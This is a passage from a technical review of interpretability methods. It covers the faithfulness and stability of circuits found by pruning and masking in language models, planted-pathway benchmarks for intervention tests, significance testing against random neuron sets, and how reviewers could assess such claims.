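The clearest failure came from a version of the name task in which the model reads a sentence with two names and must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which the names differed in gender. On these sentences, a circuit could choose correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

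Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish the correct rule from the wrong one, which uses the second name. The intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these sentences, so it couldn't have relied only on the wrong rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times, changing only the starting scores and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits had passed the test by using the second name, and they gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender.

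*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this kind of ambiguity. It counts a circuit as faithful if its performance is within a small tolerance ε of the full model's, and calls circuits non-unique if two different ones meet that standard. It measures their overlap as the intersection over union of their connections. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 10 have an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05.

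A small overlap doesn't show that either circuit is wrong, because the intact model may do the same job in two places. But even good scores for both sufficiency and necessity can leave it unclear whether the intact model uses the circuit's mechanism. Suppose four units each add 1 to the margin in favour of the pronoun matching the first name. Unit P adds 4 in favour of the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, and unit Q always contributes the opposite of P, so the two cancel on every sentence. The table gives the margin for the correct pronoun, with masked units contributing zero.

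| Active units | Names of different gender | Names of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +4 | +4 |
| The four matching units | +4 | +4 |
| P alone | +4 | −4 |
| All except P | 0 | +8 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |

On sentences whose two names differ in gender, P alone gets perfect scores, *F* = 4/4 = 1 and *K* = 0/4 = 0. The four matching units get the same scores, although the two circuits share no units. Adding sentences with two names of the same gender would rule out P, but an experimenter who did not think of the second rule would have no obvious reason to add them.

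### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

The rescaling that partly hides the loss of an attention head can also make a small circuit look sufficient. In the replication, the residual stream just before the final normalisation was smaller in pruned models than in intact ones, so the normalisation amplified whatever remained.

Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct token, for a total of 10, and normalisation divides this by 50 to give 0.2. A circuit that keeps only 10 nodes adds 1. If the stream has also shrunk to a tenth of its original size, normalisation divides by 5, and the result is again 0.2. The circuit appears to account for the full result even though it supplies a tenth of the original signal.

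Freezing the factor at its value in the intact model prevents this. With the factor fixed at 50, the signal in this example falls to 0.02. In the replication, freezing the factors produced much larger circuits at the same loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the wider of two models, freezing produced circuits that did better when the names had the same gender, but in the narrower model it produced circuits that did worse. The researcher couldn't explain the difference, but noted that each set of 100 runs used settings from a single earlier search. The runs in a set are therefore not fully independent, and one set may have had worse settings.

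Another step in the OpenAI team's procedure can amplify a weak signal. After pruning, the team scaled and shifted the output logits to make the circuit's confidence fit the task better, though they were unsure whether this was justified in general. If a circuit gives the right completion a logit only 0.2 higher than the wrong one on every prompt, its loss is 0.60. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the loss to 0.13, which meets the team's target of 0.15.

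Arora and colleagues freeze the normalisation factors when they rank neurons, but they test their circuits in the original model, where the factors can change. Rescaling could therefore affect their scores. How much it affects them depends on whether mean masking shrinks the residual stream in Llama.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measures circuit sizes in image models that had some of their weights removed after training. It clamps normalisation and compares circuits that reproduce their model's behaviour equally well. Four such models had circuits larger than the dense model's by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, since that team trained language models to be sparse from the start. But it does show that removing weights need not make circuits smaller, even though the removal made the weights more modular.

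### Letting an opponent choose the masks

A researcher who replied to the replication argued that cancelling errors could be a general problem. When an experimenter masks many nodes in a large network, the resulting errors may offset one another, and a search can find sets of nodes whose removal causes errors that produce the desired answer. The researcher had seen this when pruning other networks and suspected that it also affected recent work on neurons, but had not checked.

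The proposed remedy is to keep the circuit's nodes and mask only some of the others, rather than all of them at once. The experimenter selects the nodes to mask at random or with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that looks for the subset whose masking does the most damage. If the nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant, masking any subset of them should make little difference.

In the example above, P fails this test because the adversary can leave Q active and mask the four matching units, which reduces the margin from 4 to 0. The four matching units fail too, because the adversary can mask P and leave Q active. Only the full set of six units passes. That is a reasonable result if the aim is to account for everything active in the model, but this circuit is larger than the one that produces the correct answer.

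The reply also suggests that this method makes freezing normalisation unnecessary. This is probably because the adversary can leave many of the other nodes active, which keeps the residual stream close to its normal size. A circuit that works only when the stream shrinks would then fail.

An adversary that is free to choose any mask can also break a good circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses adversarial masks to train a decomposition of a model's weights, considers networks that contain more circuits than neurons. Each circuit not in use on a given input adds a little noise. Normally the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, but an adversary could mask only the negative ones, leaving the positive ones to add up.

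For example, if 100 unused circuits each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1 or −1. Masking all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, enough to change many answers. To prevent this, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* requires the adversary to use the same mask for every input in a batch. If the signs vary independently between inputs, a mask that leaves 50 of the circuits will usually leave a total of about 0.7 or −0.7 on each input. The adversary then has to find faults that recur across inputs. P and Q would still fail to cancel under a shared mask, because their contributions follow a consistent rule.

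### Planting a hidden pathway

Researchers can't easily measure how often a test falsely confirms an explanation when they don't know the true mechanism. Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They were looking for pernicious divergence, and could switch the pathways off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

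The main tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one layer and token, instead of masking everything outside a circuit, and succeeded if the model's answer switched to match a second prompt.

Each hidden unit reads the input to a later MLP block in a particular direction *u*. Its activation is

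$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\ u^\top \tilde{x} - b\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised input to the block. They set the threshold *b* slightly above the highest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is exactly zero on all of them and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes the value above *b* activates the unit. For most kinds of pathway, going over by one standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3.

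The study planted 24 units at a time and tested four kinds of pathway. The first adds new silent units that write directly to the output. The second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the same drive over 64 neurons. The fourth, which is the hardest to detect, spreads the drive over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual. In total, the study covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions.

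They labelled a successful answer a wrong-mechanism success if it flipped back when they switched the pathway off. They then tested how well various measures separated these cases from genuine successes, scoring each measure by the area under the ROC curve. Here, that is the probability that the measure ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

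Distance from natural states did not reliably distinguish genuine successes from those through a planted pathway. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and a related local measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change to the state, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

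When failed interventions were included, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying which interventions relied mostly on a planted pathway. A measure can therefore look useful across all interventions and still fail on the successful ones, which are the ones researchers cite as evidence.

### Clamping later units to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose a test they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that produce the same answer as the intervention. They then repeat the intervention while keeping every such neuron within its range, and measure how much of the answer's margin disappears:

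$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |D|}.$$

*D* is the logit difference after the intervention, and $D_{\text{clamp}}$ is that difference with the later neurons clamped. If *D* is 3, clamping changes it to −1, and a typical natural margin is 4, then HPC is (3 − (−1))/4 = 1.

In the earlier three-unit network of Grant and colleagues, one altered state reaches "class A" entirely through $u_3$, a unit that is zero on all natural inputs. Clamping $u_3$ at zero returns the answer to class B. The other altered state uses $u_1$ at a value it takes on natural inputs, so clamping leaves its answer unchanged.

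The next table gives average scores for detecting wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" pathways push some individual units outside their natural range, and "in-range" pathways push none outside it. The last column gives scores for a version that first replaces the later activity with a close match built from similar natural activity.

| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Clamping after matching, in-range |
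|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
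| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping did well on visible pathways in every model, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00. A simpler method, which only measures how unusual the later activity is, scored between 0.57 and 0.94 on the same cases. Unusual activity may not affect the answer, and clamping tests whether it does.

The benchmark's design partly explains the good scores, because clamping a new silent unit forces it to zero, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to decide whether the success was genuine. They treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test. On the in-range pathways, clamping was unreliable, and matching the activity to natural examples helped in only some models.

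Reporting the scores to two decimal places also overstates their precision. They are averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

### Training an intervention to succeed

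Some interventions also involve a search. For example, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the residual stream so that swapping the value along it between two prompts changes the answer as intended. Liu and Chen found that DAS, like pruning, often used a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

When DAS was trained on models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task. For agreement, the proportion was only 0.2 to 7 per cent in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence for the natural mechanism if training could have found an easier way to succeed.

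In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual later activity reduced the proportion of successes on the gender task that relied mainly on a visible pathway from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, so the natural mechanism was available, but training without the penalty had rarely used it.

The penalty did not stop the search from succeeding through planted pathways when it had no access to the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen excluded from the search the main directions of variation in the residual stream and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. With the penalty, this restricted search still succeeded on 17 to 41 per cent of gender examples with visible pathways, and planted pathways dominated at least 92 per cent of those successes.

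### Results in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. So Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways and counted successes with an HPC above 1, where activity outside the natural range supplies more than a typical natural margin.

At most 0.8 per cent of successes exceeded that threshold in any model or task with whole-vector patches, shifts along the difference between class averages, or ordinary DAS. Even restricted DAS usually stayed below it. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded only one main direction and the original DAS direction succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. The simplest explanation is that the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

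Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When the search excluded one main direction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1. All of them came from interventions at the final token that pushed normally active neurons outside their range. Liu and Chen call these candidates because they don't know the true mechanism. Later layers may also compensate when neurons are clamped, which can make the answer seem to depend on those neurons more than it does.

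The same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway was visible, but at most 2.6 per cent when it was in-range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that these interventions rarely depend on visible pathways in these tasks, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of normal values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token and, in the two largest models, only about half of the later layers.

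The low rates also don't show that pruned circuits are usually faithful. Changing the residual stream at one site leaves most of the network intact, whereas a sufficiency test replaces the values of nearly all candidate units, often after a search for the most favourable set. Clamping nodes to their natural range could help there too. In the replicated circuit, the node that was positive for male names in the intact model was negative for female names after pruning, so it might fail a clamped test. A node whose values stay within the natural range but serve a new function would still pass, so the experimenter would also have to compare its values in the intact and pruned networks prompt by prompt.

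## Repetition across seeds and settings, and what reviewers ask for

A masking experiment can give the predicted result because of the particular prompts, random control sets or search settings the researchers happened to use. Repeating the experiment can reveal this, but each kind of repetition varies only part of the procedure. Suppose researchers use one set of prompts to find 50 neurons, then compare the effect of masking them with the effect of masking ten random sets of neurons. The comparison helps show whether the 50 neurons are unusual, but not whether a search with new prompts would find the same ones.

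| What varies | What stays fixed | What a consistent result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed (starting weights and order of the data) | Architecture, training data, search method | Models trained this way develop such units |
| Search for units | Model and prompts | The chosen units don't depend on arbitrary details of the search |
| Data sample | Model and search method | The units matter for the task, not just for these prompts |
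| Random control sets | Model, tested units, prompts | The tested units do more damage than most comparable sets |
| Masking settings | Model, tested units, prompts | The damage doesn't depend on one replacement value, amount or metric |

A claim about one released model doesn't require new training runs, but a claim about models in general does. Researchers then have to repeat the search in each newly trained model, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neuron 512 in one model to resemble neuron 512 in another. Researchers can still compare how many neurons each search finds, which layers they are in, and how much damage masking them does.

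Repeating a test reduces the influence of chance, but it does not correct an error that every run shares. In the audit of weight rows, the most repeatable rankings were among the least valid.

### How much circuits vary with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimate from a sample. For a prompt *x* and an altered version *x*′, they define the importance of a connection *e* as

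$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where *M* is the value that passes along the connection and *Y* is the output metric. The quantity of interest is the average of *S* over all prompts of the relevant kind. Researchers estimate it from a limited dataset, then keep the connections with the highest scores.

Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly for every connection in GPT-2 small and every prompt. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

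This variation doesn't by itself make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Connections with large effects would stay in the circuit from one sample to the next, while those near the cut-off would be included in some samples and not in others.

To see how much the circuits themselves changed, the researchers used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the original and altered inputs. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits that perform the name task, subject–verb agreement and a task whose answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of each original dataset and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index (intersection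 over union). They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What varied | Circuit error, all results | Overlap, all results | Circuit error, shared cases | Overlap, shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
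| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last two columns are averages of the study's detailed results for the five model-task combinations that appear under all three conditions. They are a fairer comparison because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and the Llama circuits for agreement had very high errors.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise. That is hard to explain statistically, since two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. For Llama's name task, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples but only 0.15 with new datasets, which suggests that something besides the resampling had also changed, possibly the size of the datasets.

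Many of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. With bootstrap samples, the two Llama models' circuits for the name task disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, and their average overlaps were only 0.39 and 0.34. The equivalent GPT-2 circuits are more informative because they disagreed with the model on only 11 per cent of prompts. Their average overlap was 0.67, equivalent to two 20-connection circuits sharing 16 connections. Most of the circuit therefore recurs, though there is some doubt about individual connections.

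Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations met this standard. It was the agreement task in GPT-2, which had an overlap of 1.00, but the circuit found with the standard settings contained a single connection. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one of six connections reduces the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, while replacing two of 20 reduces it only to 18/22, or 0.82.

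### Changing only the search

Search settings can matter as much as the data. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet their errors were almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and several settings together, producing 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only a few appeared in more than 80 per cent of them. The most common connection, from the eleventh MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent. A researcher could make a stronger claim about these few connections than about any complete circuit.

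Details that should be irrelevant can also change the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that the search method ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order of attention heads within each layer changed. ACDC works backwards through the model and removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. If two heads do the same job, it can remove the one it examines first and then has to keep the other. EAP makes no random choices, but it also found different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts for the name task.

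Some of this instability comes from the ranking method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG with a newer method, CEAP, in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable when the data changed and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. The researchers also found that different prompt templates for the same task activated distinct circuits. If a dataset mixes templates, the circuit may therefore depend on how many prompts it includes from each template.

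### Stable components and specific neurons

Li and Subramani measured how much the important units change from prompt to prompt. They used six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest importance scores. They defined the task circuit as the units selected for at least half of the prompts, and reuse as the average share of a prompt's selected units that belonged to this circuit.

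The researchers ranked the units with EAP-IG and with RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to find neuron circuits. Components here are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The researchers then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is masked, minus the average accuracy lost on that task when the other tasks' circuits are masked.

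| Units | Ranking method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |

Component circuits were stable across prompts, but masking one task's circuit usually hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task. Both findings probably have the same cause. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. If the model needs these blocks for almost any text, they will appear in the circuit for every prompt and every task.

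Neuron circuits were much more specific, although few neurons recurred across prompts. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the top 10 per cent for each prompt is about 22,900, and 3.9 per cent of those is about 900. That recurrence is still well above chance, because a neuron would almost never appear for half of 1,000 prompts if the selection were random.

Neurons can have a consistent role even when reuse is low. Suppose a task has three equally common kinds of prompt, and the model uses a separate set of neurons for each. No neuron would reach the 50 per cent threshold, so reuse would be zero, even though the kind of prompt perfectly predicts which neurons the model uses. Low reuse is evidence against the claim that one fixed list of neurons explains the task, but narrower claims about particular kinds of prompt could still be right.

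Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random control that had the same number and types of units. They define necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control masked} - \text{accuracy with circuit masked}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}.$$

Masking neuron circuits generally did more damage than masking their controls, but masking the name task's circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged. The controls did not match the circuits layer by layer. In the audit of weight rows, the choice of layers explained much of one method's advantage over random masking, so it could also explain some of the measured necessity here. It is less likely to explain the specificity results, which compare circuits found by the same method for different tasks.

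The two ranking methods found quite different circuits for the same task. Their neuron circuits had an average overlap of 0.16, which means that two equal sets of 100 neurons would share about 28. Their component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's component circuits for different tasks, so changing the ranking method altered the component circuit more than changing the task did. With both methods, however, component circuits were more stable and neuron circuits more specific. This overall pattern also held with mean masking, so it has better support than any particular list of units.

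None of these studies trained the same model repeatedly with different seeds. Li and Subramani examined saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from different stages of one training run. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. This shows that the stability of a circuit can change as a model learns, but not how much it would vary between separately trained models.

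### When a ten-seed average reverses the result

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features from a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large dictionary, which in this case had 32,768 features.

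The researchers trained two classifiers to judge film reviews as positive or negative from these features. They used SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions. To see whether the features also affected GPT-2, they increased one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They then calculated the rank correlation between the size of each feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect.

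The first experiment used 20 features drawn at random from 116 candidates. The researchers later repeated the draw with ten seeds and also tested all 116 features.

| Classifier | First draw (seed 0) | Average of ten seeds | 95% interval for the average | All 116 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.083 | +0.264 | 0.149 to 0.382 | +0.241 |
| Small MLP | −0.298 | +0.189 | 0.024 to 0.342 | +0.210 |

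The average reverses the sign of the original result for both classifiers, but the seeds changed only which features the researchers tested. GPT-2, the autoencoder and the classifiers stayed the same, so the result does not show that the relationship changes between training runs.

The original correlations were also too uncertain to show whether the relationship was positive or negative. If SHAP scores and effects were unrelated, a rank correlation based on 20 features would have a standard error of about 0.23. In the first draw, the p-values were 0.73 for the linear classifier and 0.20 for the MLP.

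Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the first draw was typical by counting how many draws had a correlation at least as large in absolute value. For the linear classifier, all ten did. This check ignores the sign, and the reported test statistics imply that nine of the ten correlations were positive, with seed 0 apparently the exception. Plotting all ten values would have made the problem easier to see.

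None of the 80 individual tests with the linear classifier, or the 70 with the MLP, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each test used only 20 features and could easily miss a modest relationship, so these results are consistent with the positive averages. However, ten draws of 20 from a pool of 116 must reuse many features, so they are not independent replications, and the intervals around the averages are probably too narrow.

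Testing all 116 features avoids the problem of random draws. When the researchers altered every token position, only the linear classifier's correlation remained significant after correction. When they altered only the final token, the one SHAP had scored, the correlations were 0.256 and 0.279, and both remained significant. These results suggest a modest positive relationship for this model and task.

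Agreement between attribution methods was a poor indicator of their accuracy. For the MLP classifier, scores from three methods correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects at the final token. Similar scores from another attribution method therefore can't replace repeating the intervention.

### Significance tests against random sets

To test whether a set of neurons does unusual damage, an experimenter can mask *n* matched random sets and count how many, *r*, do at least as much damage. The p-value is

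$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the tested set itself. If that set were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to hold any position in a ranking of all *n* + 1 sets by damage, so its probability of being among the *r* + 1 most damaging would be (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Without the added 1, a test in which no random set did as much damage would give an impossible p-value of zero.

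The number of random sets limits what the test can show. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result misses the usual 0.05 threshold if one random set does as much damage as the tested one. If exactly one does, the true share of random sets that do this much damage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 per cent. With 199 random sets, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.005.

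Researchers who test many explanations need more random sets. For 80 explanations, the simplest correction for multiple testing divides 0.05 by 80, which gives a threshold of 0.000625. Reaching it requires at least 1,599 random sets per explanation. Trying several replacement values or metrics and reporting only the best result also raises the chance of a false positive, even with a single explanation.

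The test is also invalid if researchers choose the neurons because masking them does a lot of damage on the test prompts. The random sets were not selected this way, so the comparison favours the chosen neurons. Researchers can avoid this by using separate prompts to choose the neurons and to test them.

A small p-value shows that a set is unusual, but not that its explanation is correct. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether circuits are sufficient, necessary and free of unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had found in trained models were far from random subnetworks but did not fully meet these criteria. For example, removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits barely affected how well they approximated the model.

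### What reviewers ask for

Conference checklists encourage authors to repeat experiments, but their questions are general. According to Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, the 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, included a question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2023 the checklist also mentioned other information about statistical significance. Recht considers the original question reasonable but criticises the later additions as "statistics creep".

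Even the original question can leave out the variation that matters in a masking study. EAP gives the same circuit whenever the model, prompts and settings are the same, so changing the random seed would produce no error bars. Yet changing the names in the prompts can produce a different circuit. A reviewer therefore needs to ask what varied between runs and whether that variation is relevant to the paper's claim. The checklist also lets authors answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required.

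Other proposals concern the claims researchers make. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt asked researchers to state which outcomes would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. They also warned that analysts' many choices of data and comparisons can lead to misleading conclusions. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers who make causal claims should disclose the assumptions behind them. For a masking study, one such assumption is that the replacement value does little damage of its own.

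Morcos and Leavitt also describe a useful control from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. Several methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced all the model's trained weights with random ones. To apply the same control to a neuron explanation, researchers can run the whole search and masking test on an untrained network. If the explanation looks just as convincing there, the procedure isn't detecting something the model learned.

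There seems to be no systematic study of peer reviews of masking papers. *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* examines how authors' replies affect reviewers' ratings at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, but it covers submissions in general. ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, so readers can still look up the reviews of individual masking papers.

One of these is *Interpretability in the Wild*, which explained how GPT-2 small performs the name task using 28 attention heads. According to a researcher who helped with the authors' replies, early versions described the task as completing a sentence with the right name, but the experiments had tested only whether the model preferred that name to the other one in the sentence. A critical reviewer pointed out the difference, and the authors corrected the definition near the end of the review.

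The same reviewer questioned the average logit difference, which can hide the large variation between prompts that Miller and colleagues later found in this circuit. The programme chairs asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and for changes to unsupported claims. The authors toned down several claims but kept the average logit difference as the main measure.

Researchers also need somewhere to publish failed replications. NeurIPS (2026) lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type in its reviewing guidelines. Researchers whose reproducibility papers are accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* can also present them through a reproducibility challenge linked to NeurIPS. These options could give researchers more reason to report that a set of neurons failed a test under new settings.

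### Assessing an invented submission

Suppose a paper claims that a language model uses 50 particular neurons to process French. Setting them to zero reduces accuracy on a French test from 80 to 50 per cent. Of 20 random sets of neurons, matched in number, type and layer, one reduces accuracy as much when set to zero. Replacing the original 50 neurons' values with their means instead reduces accuracy only to 76 per cent. On a German test, where the intact model also scores 80 per cent, setting the 50 neurons to zero reduces accuracy to 52 per cent.

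The comparison with random sets gives *p* = (1 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.095. A random set would therefore have at most a 9.5 per cent chance of ranking this high among the 21 sets, which isn't the same as the probability that the explanation is wrong. The evidence is suggestive but weak, and the reviewer should ask for the results of all 20 random sets. If 19 of them did almost no damage and one caused a collapse, that set may have included a neuron the whole model depends on, and the 50 French neurons could include one too.

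Mean masking reduces the damage from 30 points to 4. The interpretation depends on which texts were averaged. If they were all French, the means may have preserved a constant signal that the text is French, so the small effect would not count strongly against the explanation. If they were in many languages, the means would have removed most of that signal, and the result would suggest that most of the original damage came from setting the neurons to zero.

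The remaining 4-point loss is also uncertain. If the test has 500 questions, a 4-point loss means 20 fewer correct answers. The standard error of that change is about 1.3 points if the model loses 30 correct answers and gains 10, but about 2.8 points if it loses 110 and gains 90. In the second case, the loss could easily be due to chance. The paper should report how many answers changed in each direction.

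The German result most weakens the claim that the neurons are specific to French. Masking them lowered accuracy by 30 points in French and 28 in German. With 500 questions per test, each masked score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between the two drops is too small to support the claim. The neurons might process several languages, or masking them might harm the model in general. The paper needs tests in English and on a task unrelated to language to distinguish these possibilities.

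The results support only a narrower claim, that setting these 50 neurons to zero harms this model on both tests and, on the French test, does more damage than 19 of the 20 random sets. They do not show that the neurons represent French or that the model needs the information they carry.

The most useful next experiment would replace the neurons' values with means computed over text in many languages, and do the same for 199 matched random sets. The authors should test every set in French, German and English, using prompts that played no part in finding the neurons. For each set, they can subtract the loss in German from the loss in French, then check whether the difference for the identified neurons is unusual compared with the random sets.

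Suppose French accuracy falls by 4 points, German and English accuracy stay the same, and only three of the 199 random sets produce as large a difference between French and German. The p-value is then (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02, which would support a small contribution specific to French among these languages. If German accuracy also falls by 4 points, the authors should stop calling the masked neurons "French neurons".

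It would also help to set each of the 50 neurons to zero separately, and to repeat the original test 50 times, leaving a different neuron intact each time. If leaving one neuron intact prevents most of the damage, the result depends mainly on that neuron. These 100 runs can still miss a small group of neurons that compensate for one another, so the tests should also include runs that leave larger groups intact.

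Next, they should repeat the search on new samples of French text. If it keeps finding different neurons with similar effects, they may still be able to claim that the model has neurons specific to French, but not that these 50 are the complete set. Training new models would be much more expensive, and they would need to do it only if they wanted to claim that other models develop similar neurons.
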